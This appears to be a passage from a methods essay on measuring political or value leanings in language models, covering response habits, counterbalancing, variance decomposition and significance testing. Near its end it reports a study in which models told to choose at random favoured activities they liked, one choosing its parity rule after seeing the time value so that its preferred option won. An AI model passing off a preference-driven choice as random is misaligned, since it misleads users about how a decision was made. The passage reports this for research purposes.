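In survey research, acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the effect in people. Models can have the opposite habit. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the 2025 study found a bias towards "No" in English.

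The remedy for either habit is to use equal numbers of statements where agreeing is left-wing and where agreeing is right-wing. Let a₊ be the model's excess agreement, compared with the target, on the left-wing statements, and a₋ its excess agreement on the right-wing ones. Then:

lean = (a₊ − a₋) / 2

habit = (a₊ + a₋) / 2

If both excesses are +0.15, as in the earlier example of taxes and immigration, the lean is zero and the habit is 0.15. If they are +0.15 and −0.05, the lean is 0.10 to the left and the habit is 0.05. The calculation assumes the habit is equally strong on both kinds of statement, which is more plausible when the statements are matched opposites.

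Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 post-trained models and 20,993 people who took a 300-item personality test. People who agreed more with statements such as "I worry about things" agreed less with statements such as "I keep my cool" (correlation −0.82). Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so a model that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other. Across five traits, response habits accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. These figures measure only differences, so they would not reveal a trait that all the models shared. But the models' trait estimates clustered near the middle of the scale, which makes a strong common trait less likely.

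The same study shows why agreement among items can be misleading. The models' answers were consistent enough to suggest a coherent trait on tests where nearly all statements pointed the same way, but the consistency fell to about zero on balanced tests. Reversing the response scale throughout a test did not help, because a model that prefers high numbers then looks low on the trait for every item instead of high. The test therefore needs a balance of statements that point in each direction.

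A yes/no question combines several habits in one answer. Huang separated them by asking whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, swapping the order of "yes" and "no", and then repeating the test with neutral labels. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull and negative values mean a pull away from "yes", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. The word "yes" accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost free of bias in the same test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer. In the yes/no version, the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative answer, so opposite pulls can cancel out.

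All 23 model settings that Huang tested showed at least one such habit. The intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons, so the large effects are better evidence than the count of 23. Reasoning reduced the largest effects, moving Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero, but it did not remove them from every model. Response habits are therefore still a problem for tests of 2026 models, and matched opposite questions are needed even when a model passes a simpler check.

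*GYROval* calls reordering the options the only workable remedy for commercial models that return text, but Huang's results suggest another. Models described their decision in their own words, with no options to choose from, and a second model classified the reply. About 97.5% of replies contained a clear decision, and classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. Researchers could use the same method in a survey experiment, as long as they check that the classifier is unbiased.

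Choosing the midpoint too often produces a subtler false lean. Suppose 30% of a population takes the left-wing side, 20% chooses "neither" and 50% takes the right-wing side. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.40. A model that gives these answers 15%, 60% and 25% of the time keeps the same ratio of left to right but averages 0.45. Its keyed deviation is therefore +0.05, which looks like a left-wing lean. If the population had leaned left, the same habit would have looked like a right-wing lean.

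The experimenter can check for this by also computing the left-wing share among answers that take a side, which is 37.5% in both cases here. The experimenter can also run a version without the middle option, but using only that version can cause other problems. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemma model leaned towards agreement when it had only two options, and a Mistral model sometimes expressed a neutral view by giving a value that was not on the two-point scale.

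### Flattening and sharpening

Counterbalancing removes the direction of a habit but can leave the model's answers too close to an even split. A model that always answers "A" will appear to choose each of two options half the time when the results are averaged over both orders. Weaker habits have a similar effect. Suppose a model would choose the left-wing answer 73% of the time without any habit, which is a log-odds of 1. If a preference for the first option raises the log-odds by 3 when the left-wing answer comes first and lowers it by 3 when it comes second, the share becomes 98% in one order and 12% in the other. The average is 55%, so against a target of 73%, the model appears to lean right by 18 points.

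If token probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds avoids this flattening. In this example the log-odds are 4 and −2, and their average of 1 converts back to the original 73%. With sampled answers, the experimenter usually has to average shares and deal with the flattening afterwards.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, first posted in 2023, found that every model it tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, had a substantial preference for or against the label "A" on census questions. After the researchers averaged over random orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, even where nearly all Americans give the same answer. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census data, was closer to that data than to a uniform distribution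 on only 6 of 25 questions.

Randomising the order also removed most of the apparent differences between models in how well they matched human groups. The models still tended to resemble whichever group was most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier reported that base models best matched the opinions of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. In the same polls, these were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were closest to uniform. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, gave the least even answers of the age and marital-status groups. The resemblance therefore gives no reason to think that the models had a moderate Christian persona. These results come from older models and prompts that named no population, but any model with flattened answers could be misread in the same way.

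Flattening can produce a false lean. For example, if the left-wing option has target shares of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 on three items, a model that halves the log-odds of each gives shares of about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.33. All three keyed deviations are positive, with an average of +0.11, though the model has only moved every answer towards 50%. Sharpening moves answers away from 50%, so doubling the log-odds turns a left-wing majority of 60% into 69%.

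A regression across items can separate these distortions from a lean:

logit(model share) = b × logit(target share) + d

The logit is the log-odds, and both shares refer to the left-wing option. The slope b measures strength, and is 1 if the model reproduces the differences between items, below 1 if it understates them and above 1 if it exaggerates them. The intercept d measures direction. It is the model's lean in log-odds on an item that divides the population evenly, since the target's logit is zero there. A model that matches the target exactly has b = 1 and d = 0.

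The items must have target shares on both sides of 0.5. The table compares a flattened model with one that has a real left-wing lean.

| Target share | Flattened (b = 0.5, d = 0) | Leaning left (b = 1, d = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

On the first two rows, the models are either identical or about 6 points apart, a difference that is hard to detect with 100 answers per item. On the last two, their deviations have opposite signs. If every target share were 0.30, no amount of data could separate b from d. With shares of only 0.20 and 0.30, estimating d requires extending a line well beyond the data.

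Each topic should also include both items with left-wing majorities and items with right-wing majorities. A model may have less information about public opinion on immigration than on taxes, and flatten its distributions only for the immigration items. If those items all have right-wing majorities, a single regression over all topics could still show a left-wing lean.

With sampled answers, fitting the equation as a logistic regression on the counts is better because it avoids infinite log-odds. The experimenter should also fit it separately for each format and language, since b may differ between them.

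Very confident models are also hard to test, because their shares are so close to 0 or 1 that even a large push hardly moves them. Huang fitted a similar curve, with the model's own ratings in place of a human target, to check whether small biases meant real resistance to framing. They did for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, since 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were near the model's point of indifference, where a bias would have been visible. Gemini 3 Flash also looked nearly unbiased overall, but only three dilemmas were near that point, and the fit suggested two large biases in opposite directions. A persona test needs questions on which the model itself is divided, and the pilot can show which kinds of question those are.

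## Testing whether deviations share a direction

Researchers who call a model's deviations "correlated" can mean three different things:

- (a) Agreement across topics: one model's keyed deviations have the same sign on taxes, immigration and other subjects.
- (b) Repetition across prompts: one model's deviations on particular items recur when the prompt changes.
- (c) Agreement across models: among many models, those that lean further left on one topic also lean further left on another.

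Only agreement across topics directly tests whether a single model has a persona. The other two can hold for a model with no overall lean and fail for a model with a strong lean, but they help explain a result.

Repetition across prompts matters most when a model's keyed deviations average zero. Errors that stay the same across prompts but cancel out across items, like those of the four items in two formats, fit the idiosyncratic account. If the deviations change with every wording, they could hide a small lean, so the zero average is weaker evidence that there is none.

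Agreement across models concerns the differences between models. Here are invented keyed deviations for three of them.

| | Taxes | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Model 2 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Model 3 | +0.08 | −0.02 |

The correlation between the columns is 1, even though every model leans left on taxes and right on immigration. Conversely, if all models had the same left-wing persona to the same degree, they would hardly differ, and the correlation could be near zero. A positive correlation shows that something makes models differ on both topics at once. That could be a persona that is stronger in some models, or a response habit like the ones behind most of the differences between models on the personality test Meyer and colleagues analysed.

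Different models can also make the same errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on several aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with an estimate of how much each teacher's pupils had learned, squared the errors and split the variation by source. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation and the choice of prompt for about 2%. When they kept the sign of the errors, which squaring removes, the share due to particular combinations of lesson and aspect, regardless of model, rose substantially, so the models tended to err in the same direction on the same lesson. Hardy and Kim suspect that common pre-training is the cause. An error that most models make is weak evidence about one model's persona, unless post-training has given them all a similar one.

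### Splitting a deviation into its parts

In a crossed design, let a version be one combination of framing, language and format. The keyed deviation of item i, on topic t, in version v, is then:

D = m + T(t) + I(i) + V(v) + TV(t, v) + IV(i, v) + noise

m is the overall lean, T is how far a topic departs from m, I is how far an item departs from its topic, and V is how far a version shifts every item. The interactions TV and IV account for versions that affect only some topics or items, such as a Spanish translation that shifts only the answers on immigration. Noise is the variation between repeats of an identical prompt.

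| Term | If one persona causes the deviations | If they are idiosyncratic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lean (m) | Clearly different from zero | Near zero |
| Topic (T) | Small compared with m | Any size, with signs on both sides |
| Item (I) | Small compared with m | Large, if errors repeat across versions |
| Version (V) | Small compared with m | Small |
| Interactions (TV, IV) | Small compared with m | Large, if errors depend on the prompt |
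| Noise | Any size | Any size |

A large version term suggests a response habit or a habit specific to text in one language. A large m can still come from a skewed corpus rather than a persona.

The size of m relative to the spread between topics matters. If m is 0.08 and the topics have a standard deviation of 0.06, about 91% of topics lean left, assuming a normal distribution. If m is only 0.02, about 63% do. With enough topics, either value of m would be statistically significant, but most people wouldn't say a model has a left-wing persona if it leans right on more than a third of topics.

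Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, can be used to estimate these terms. It treats a measurement as the result of several sources of variation, or facets, such as the test item and the person who marks it. Suppose the averages for 12 topics have a variance of 0.0036. Some of that variance would exist even if all topics were alike, because each average depends on which items it includes. If items within a topic have a standard deviation of 0.10 and there are 10 per topic, they contribute 0.10²/10 = 0.001 to the variance. This leaves 0.0026 for real differences between topics, or a standard deviation of about 0.05. Standard software does the same subtraction for all the terms together.

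The researcher must also decide which facets are random, meaning samples from a larger set that the conclusion should cover. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random, but treats the model and temperature as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. A persona test should treat topics and items as random, because the claim is that the lean would also appear on untested topics. Three languages are too few to represent all languages, so it's better to treat them as fixed, report results for each one separately and limit the conclusion to them.

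Researchers usually report these estimates as shares of variance. For a single model, the shares leave out the overall lean, m, because a constant has no variance. The model may lean left on nearly every topic even if items account for 70% of the variance, so the results have to include m as well.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 post-trained models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as arousal, concreteness and morality, with five repetitions of each rating. They split each rating into a part common to all models, an offset for the model, a part specific to that model and word, and noise. The part specific to model and word averaged 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender, so the models have repeatable quirks about particular words. However, the five repetitions used the same prompt,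 so a model's reaction to the prompt's wording would count as part of its individuality. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the quirks persist in other settings.

They treat the model's offset as response bias, which is sensible for their purpose. In a test with balanced keys, though, a persona's lean would appear in the offset. A model that rates most words as more moral than other models do may be lenient or may just tend to give high numbers, and we can't tell which from a scale that runs in one direction. They also measure the offset relative to other models, so a lean that all 10 shared would not appear in it.

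A decomposition that leaves out the interactions is harder to interpret. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), models with assigned personas answered situational judgment tests, which describe a scenario and ask how to respond. The scenario explained about 39% of the variance in the answers, and the assigned persona about 3.7%. The analysis had no term for persona effects that vary by scenario, so any such effects went into the remainder with the noise. A persona test with no TV and IV terms would have the same problem.

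### Counting topics, not prompts

Suppose an experimenter tests 12 topics, with 10 items per topic and two wordings per item, which makes 240 prompts. The average keyed deviation is 0.08, and the 12 topic averages have a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error of the lean is 0.06/√12 = 0.017, so t = 0.08/0.017 = 4.6. The 95% confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.12. If the true lean were zero, a t this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

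The 240 prompts are not independent, because prompts on the same topic share whatever error the model makes about that topic. The experiment therefore contains 12 pieces of evidence about the overall lean, each repeated 20 times. Treating the prompts as independent greatly inflates t. If prompts on the same topic all deviate by about the same amount, the standard deviation across prompts is also about 0.06, so the standard error appears to be 0.06/√240 = 0.004 and t is near 21.

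The overstatement is smaller when prompts within a topic vary. *GYROval* borrows a formula for it from survey sampling, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of prompts per topic and ρ is the correlation between prompts on the same topic. The naive t is too large by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. With 20 prompts per topic and ρ = 1, that factor is √20 = 4.5, the ratio of 21 to 4.6. If the standard deviation is 0.05 between topics and 0.10 between items within a topic, and each topic has 10 items in one wording (so n = 10), then ρ is 0.2 and the design effect is 2.8. For an average deviation of 0.08, the naive t is then 7.8 and the correct t is 4.7.

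Real evaluations show overstatements of similar size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance. If s is a prompt's score, s̄ the average over all n prompts, and c a group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) Σ over c, and over i ≠ j within c, of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

When scores within a group are unrelated, the products cancel and the two standard errors match. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times the naive one on a mathematics test with each problem translated into several languages. Translations of the same survey item also need to be grouped as one cluster.

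The clustered formula works poorly with few groups. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum is around 50, and with 11 to 20 groups a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has a real rate of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on such formulas in small evaluations and favours a Bayesian model that includes the groups. With 12 topics, the simplest solution is to average within each topic and run an ordinary t-test on the 12 averages, as in the example above. This works with few topics as long as the averages are roughly normal and the topics are separate. An error about economic policy could affect taxes, welfare and the minimum wage, for example, so a researcher might do better to group them as one topic.

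The variance terms also show where extra effort would help. Leaving out versions and noise, the variance of the estimated lean is:

Var(m) = σ²(topic)/(number of topics) + σ²(item)/(number of items in total)

With standard deviations of 0.05 between topics and 0.10 between items within a topic, 12 topics of 10 items each give a standard error of 0.017. Doubling the items per topic reduces it to 0.016, while doubling the topics, which also gives 240 items, reduces it to 0.012.

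More data can make a confidence interval less trustworthy if the data all share one condition that affects the result. Messing had language models use several prompts to judge pairs of chatbot replies that people had voted on. An interval based on one judge and one prompt was reasonably accurate with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the supposed 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt. A persona test that used a single framing could fail in the same way, no matter how many items it had.

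### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip test does not assume normality. The experimenter averages the keyed deviations within each topic, reverses the signs of some of those averages, and recalculates the overall lean. If the model has no lean and its errors are symmetric, each topic's average was as likely to fall left as right, so the altered data are as plausible as the real data. The p-value is the share of all possible sign patterns that give a lean at least as far from zero as the real one.

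With twelve topics there are 2¹² = 4,096 sign patterns, and a computer can try them all. If all 12 averages are positive, only the real pattern and its exact opposite are as extreme, so p = 2/4,096 = 0.0005. With five topics there are only 32 patterns, so p cannot fall below 2/32 = 0.06, however large the lean is. All the items, wordings and translations on a topic must change sign together, because flipping prompts one at a time would again treat them as independent.

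Helm and Priebe developed a test of this kind for their simulated shoppers, reversing signs by paraphrase instead of by topic. To check it, they split 50 paraphrases about sneakers in half and tested whether shoppers preferred one half. Both halves described the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have found a preference about 5% of the time. Two standard tests that treated the shoppers as independent found a preference more than 80% of the time in some designs, because a single paraphrase could move many shoppers in the same direction. The sign-flip test found a preference close to 5% of the time with 50 shoppers and slightly less often with 10.

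In their experiment, exchanging the two products' labels reverses the sign, which justifies the symmetry. For deviations from a target, symmetry is an extra assumption. A model with small leftward errors on most topics and large rightward errors on a few could violate it even with no average lean. Plotting the 12 averages is a reasonable way to check for symmetry.

### Errors in the target

Two versions of an item can have correlated deviations even when the model's errors are unrelated, because the experimenter subtracts the same survey estimate from both. Suppose the survey's figure is too high by u, owing to the random choice of respondents. If the model's errors in the two versions are e₁ and e₂, the measured deviations are:

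D₁ = e₁ − u and D₂ = e₂ − u

When e₁, e₂ and u are independent, the only thing the deviations have in common is u. Their covariance is therefore the variance of u, and each has a variance equal to the sum of the two error variances. The correlation is:

r = target error variance / (target error variance + model error variance)

For a yes/no question with 400 respondents and a true share of 50%, the variance of the target's sampling error is 0.5 × 0.5/400 = 0.000625. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, their variance is 0.0025. The false correlation is the target's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or 0.000625/0.003125 = 0.20, which would be statistically significant with a large set of items.

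Splitting the respondents at random and using a different half as the target for each version prevents shared sampling error from creating a correlation. The two halves have independent sampling errors, so if the model's errors are unrelated, the expected correlation is zero. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) applies the same principle to people who answered questions on two occasions. It treats only what a person's answers share across both occasions as stable signal, and a prediction made without the later answers cannot contain their noise.

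Splitting the survey into halves adds sampling noise, which weakens real correlations. If the model's own errors correlate at 0.5 between versions, sharing one target would raise the measured correlation to 0.6, while using separate halves of 200 respondents would lower it to 0.33. The researcher can correct the lower value by dividing it by the share of the variance that comes from the model, 0.0025/0.00375 = 0.67, which gives 0.5 again. If only the survey's totals are available, the researcher can instead subtract the known sampling variance from the covariance.

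The same problem affects agreement across topics if one group of respondents answered all the questions. A sample with too many left-wing people makes every target too left-wing, so an accurate model appears to lean right on all of them. Suppose 400 people answered all 12 yes/no questions, and their keyed answers to different questions correlate at 0.3. The error common to all 12 targets has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.000625) = 0.014. This error shifts all the topics equally and doesn't increase the spread between them, so the standard error of 0.017 from the earlier example doesn't include it. Adding it raises the standard error to 0.022 and reduces t from 4.6 to 3.6.

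Using different respondents for each topic or a much larger survey would remove most of this shared error. Neither would help if people on one side of politics were less willing to take surveys. Weighting can reduce that bias, but it's worth repeating the test with a survey from another organisation.

### Centred and uncentred correlations

An ordinary correlation ignores the average lean because it is centred, meaning that it subtracts each column's average before comparing the columns. An uncentred correlation skips the subtraction:

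r (uncentred) = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Suppose a model's deviations average 0.08 in both English and Spanish, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across topics in each language, but the size of a topic's deviation in English is unrelated to its size in Spanish. The centred correlation is then about zero, while the uncentred correlation is about 0.08²/(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.64, entirely because the two languages have the same average deviation.

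Centring can make a large difference in real data. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between prompts that fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.15–0.63 after centring. The uncentred figure is misleading about whether a detailed pattern carries over, but centring removes the average, which is the main result of a persona test. However, an uncentred correlation is just as high when both languages lean right, and any yes-saying habit that survives the balancing of items will raise it. It is clearer to report the average lean in each language with its confidence interval, and to add the centred correlation as a measure of how well the pattern repeats.

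### Principal components

Principal component analysis is a way to find a few underlying dimensions in a large table of results. If the table has one row per model and one column per topic, the first component is the weighted combination of topic scores that varies most between models. If the 12 topics all correlate with each other at 0.3, the first component's eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it captures, is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The total variation for 12 standardised topics is 12, so the first component accounts for about 36% of it.

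Even when topics are unrelated, chance correlations in a small table produce a first component of some size. Parallel analysis estimates how large it would be. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns, finds the first eigenvalue of each, and keeps the real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds, for example, 95% of the random ones. For 20 models and 12 topics, the first random eigenvalue is typically between 2 and 3.5, so chance alone could produce a component that captures a fifth of the variation. This method treats the models as independent, but several models from one developer may not be.

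The method usually centres each column, so, like an ordinary correlation, it misses any deviation that all the models share equally. If all 20 models leaned left by exactly 0.08 on every topic, there would be no variation to analyse. The component describes how the models differ, so it tests agreement across models. An analyst could instead study a single model, with one row for each version of the prompt, but the component would then describe how the prompt versions change that model's answers.

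Components are more useful for finding a trait that the scoring key missed, such as the libertarian persona described earlier. If both topics are keyed so that left is positive, a first component with opposite weights for open borders and high taxes would suggest that persona. A fair test of that axis would then need new items.

### Predicting a topic that the analysis left out

If a model has a persona, its deviations on some topics should help to predict its deviation on another. The researcher removes one topic, including all its items, wordings and translations, and averages the keyed deviations on the rest. That average is the prediction for the missing topic. After doing this for each topic in turn, the researcher compares the predictions with a forecast of no deviation:

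score = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the average predicted no better than assuming no deviation. For the 12 topics with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the score is 0.60. If the true lean were zero, the score would typically be slightly negative, because the predictions would only add noise.

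When the prediction is a single average, this method uses the same information as the t-test, but the score measures how much the lean matters for a new topic. The test is harder if the researcher leaves out a topic and a language at the same time. For example, a lean estimated from English questions about taxes and policing would have to predict the model's Spanish answers about immigration. Leaving out only the Spanish version of a tax question while keeping the English one is a much easier test.

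In the word ratings, Kriegmair and Wulff used a model's quirks on 13 of the scales to predict its quirks on the remaining one, and compared this with predictions from other models' quirks. The model's own quirks explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance. The quirks therefore form a pattern particular to each model. But that pattern need not come from a general character trait, because a model with an unusual understanding of one word could rate it oddly on many scales at once. A persona test avoids this problem by predicting answers about different subjects.

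### Replicating an effect in new paraphrases

A lean can also come from the particular words in a set of prompts, so the experimenter should check that it also appears with an independent set of prompts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. The study used American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models separately rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, representing combinations of the writer's age, education, social class and place of residence. Automated systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

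The personas in this study belong to the people writing the complaints, so the study doesn't test whether the system that judges the complaints has a persona of its own. The study is useful here for its method of separating the effect of a style from the effect of one particular wording.

Jev, one of the systems, gives a probability for each remedy. Priest analysed how these probabilities varied between versions of the same complaint. The table shows the sources of variation in Jev's probability of awarding money.

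| Source | Share of within-complaint variance |
|---|---|
| Style effects that appear in both sets of rewrites | 1.6% |
| Differences between the two rewriting models | 47% |
| Effects of a style on one complaint in only one set | 39% |
| Order of the options, and noise | 12% |

Only the 1.6% replicated. A study with a single rewriting model would have had no variation between rewriters, and could not have distinguished the 39% from real effects of style. On these figures, it would have attributed about three-quarters of the remaining variation to the writers' styles. Priest notes that the 39% might include real effects that only one rewriter's version of a style produces, though most of it is probably paraphrase. The analysis covers a single judging system, and Priest designed it after seeing the main results.

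A factor that explains little of the variance can still shift results in a consistent direction. Most of the 1.6% comes from styles that help some complaints and hurt others, and the average effect of style across complaints accounts for only 0.04% of the variance. But Jev's scores were slightly more generous to older, college-educated and higher-status styles in both sets of rewrites. A persona could likewise explain little of the variation in a model's answers and still shift their average.

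For a persona test, two people could independently write the framings and instructions around each survey item, and the experimenter would estimate the lean separately from each set. Similar estimates, such as 0.09 and 0.07, would be good evidence that the lean doesn't depend on a few loaded phrases. Both sets must preserve the meaning. Priest asked two other language models to check the rewrites. One reported material changes of fact in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%, with little agreement about which ones. This is another reason to leave the survey question unaltered.

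### Bounding a null result

A test that finds no significant lean may have been too small to detect one. Suppose 12 topics have an average keyed deviation of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.05, so the experiment does not rule out a left lean of 0.04. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a lean only if it is at least about 0.05.

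To show that any lean is small, the experimenter decides before collecting data how large a lean would matter, then tests whether the true lean is smaller than that in either direction. If the limit is 0.03, an equivalence test at the 5% level succeeds when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.03 and +0.03. With 12 topics and a standard deviation of 0.06, the interval extends 0.031 on either side of the average, so the test would fail even if the average were exactly zero. With about 36 topics, the test has an 80% chance of success when there is no lean.

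Priest used equivalence tests to show that the rate of monetary awards differed by less than 1 percentage point between writing styles. Priest set the equivalence limits after the main results, and so presents them as benchmarks of size. Priest also ran a positive control that changed the complaints' facts instead of their style. The systems responded 49 to 387 times as strongly to the facts as to the largest style difference, so the small style effects cannot be due to systems ignoring the text.

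A persona test can include a similar control by telling the model, in some runs, to let a mild left-wing bias affect its simulated answers. If the keyed deviations don't move, the items or the scoring key probably can't detect a lean, and a null result from the main experiment means little. If they move by 0.10 across topics and languages while the ordinary runs stay within 0.03 of zero, any persona with that trait probably has little effect on the simulated answers.

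## Tasks whose correct distribution is known

In a known-target task, such as flipping a fair coin, the task description fixes the correct output distribution. A fair coin is a cleaner target than a survey because the probability of heads is one half in any country or language and does not have to be estimated. A skewed training corpus also matters less, because the correct distribution is the same for every demographic group.

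Language models favor particular outcomes when asked to choose at random. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make several random choices, 200 times each. It chose heads in 85% of coin flips, 7 in 97% of draws from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of draws from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of draws. Choosing heads or 42 doesn't show a personality trait, so a persona test has to attach consequences to the outcomes.

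### Separating a preference from a habit

Suppose a prompt describes a fair coin flip that decides which of two tasks a model will do. The model prefers one of them, in the limited sense that it rates that task higher or chooses it more often when asked. Heads leads to the preferred task in one version, and tails leads to it in the other. The model should assign heads a probability of one half in both versions. A habit of choosing heads raises that probability equally in both, while a preference for the task raises it when heads leads to that task and lowers it when tails does.

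Let h be the effect of the label "heads" and g the effect of the preference, both in log-odds:

logit P(heads), if heads brings the preferred task = h + g

logit P(heads), if tails brings the preferred task = h − g

If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.40, their log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. The label effect is half their sum, 0.90, and the preference effect is half their difference, 1.30. For a model with no label habit, a preference effect of 1.30 corresponds to a 0.79 probability of the preferred outcome.

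Averaging the two shares of preferred outcomes, 0.90 and 0.60, would give 0.75 instead. A stronger bias toward one label would move this average closer to 0.50, just as a preference for the first option flattens survey answers.

The log-odds calculation assumes that the two effects are additive, and two probabilities aren't enough to test that assumption. The experimenter can test it with a third version in which both tasks are equally attractive. If the effects are additive, the label effect of 0.90 alone should produce heads 71% of the time.

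If the probabilities come from 100 sampled flips per version, the 95% confidence interval for the preference effect runs from 0.92 to 1.68, or from 0.71 to 0.84 as a probability. This interval applies to one pair of tasks. A claim about the model's preferences in general needs many different tasks, just as a claim about its politics needs many topics.

### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues used this swapped design in the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier. They wrote the start of a user's message that asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stops just before giving the result of the flip. The model then had to continue the user's message, which post-trained models are rarely asked to do.

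In the worked example, heads leads to a question about the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails leads to a request for help harming a large number of people. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. This example alone could reflect a strong habit of choosing heads.

The full experiment rules that out. Anthropic had already measured the model's task preferences for its system card, the document it publishes about a new model's behaviour and safety. Marks and colleagues took five preferred and five dispreferred tasks from it. They paired each preferred task with each dispreferred one and assigned them to heads and tails both ways, which made 50 inputs. For each input, they divided the probability of the preferred outcome by the combined probability of "heads" and "tails". The post-trained model gave substantially more probability to the preferred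 outcomes, while the base model it came from typically gave each outcome about 50%.

Because every pair appeared with both assignments, a habit of favoring one label would, alone, raise the preferred outcome's probability in half the inputs and lower it in the other half. The base model's results also make it less likely that the deviation simply reflects patterns in the training corpus. If ordinary stories tended to spare the reader the worse outcome, the base model should have learned that pattern too. But its 50% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a base model that made little use of the task descriptions would give the same result.

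The 50 inputs contain only ten tasks, and each task appears in ten inputs, so one unusual task could affect a fifth of the data. The tasks may also differ in ways other than how much the model prefers them. In the worked example, one task is harmless and Claude is trained to refuse the other. A model that merely avoided harmful subjects would also favour the dice question. Marks and colleagues separately found that Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the opening lines of instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, even though the text was not a dialogue. A broad aversion to harmful content could explain both results.

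Even an aversion of this kind would be a trait of the Assistant that affects text outside the Assistant's replies, which is one of the explanations Marks and colleagues offer. Such traits don't affect all of that text, though. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats but left out the usual dialogue formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. They say that completions outside dialogues usually look much like a base model's.

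### Random choices between leisure activities

A test with ordinary activities comes closer to measuring a preference. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used 100 weekend activities for a group of friends in Los Angeles, from a hike in a state park to a hunting trip. They asked each model to rate every activity from 0 to 100, four times with each of five wordings of the question. In separate conversations, a user said a group couldn't decide between two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random, without considering any preferences. The correct probability of picking either one is therefore 50%. They drew 10,000 pairs at random, so a habit of picking the first option should add noise without favouring any activity.

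The models made these choices with no tools, with a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second, or with a tool that flipped a fair coin. The table shows the correlation between an activity's average rating and how often the model picked it. This correlation should be near zero for an unbiased model. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

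| Model and reasoning setting | No tools | Time tool | Coin tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro resembled Opus 4.7, with 0.61 without tools and 0.59 with the time tool.

The general pattern has two exceptions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting. At the extra-high setting with the time tool, Opus 4.8 picked activities it had rated highly slightly less often than others. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation (−0.42 to −0.05) barely excludes zero, and with this many correlations, one such result could easily occur by chance.

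The time tool should have been enough to remove the bias, because a model could decide that an even last digit means the first activity and an odd one means the second, and then check the time. Instead, models often chose the rule after seeing the number. Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it took an even number to mean the first option, which was the mountain. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule and selected the mountain again. The coin tool leaves less room for this, because heads conventionally means the first option.

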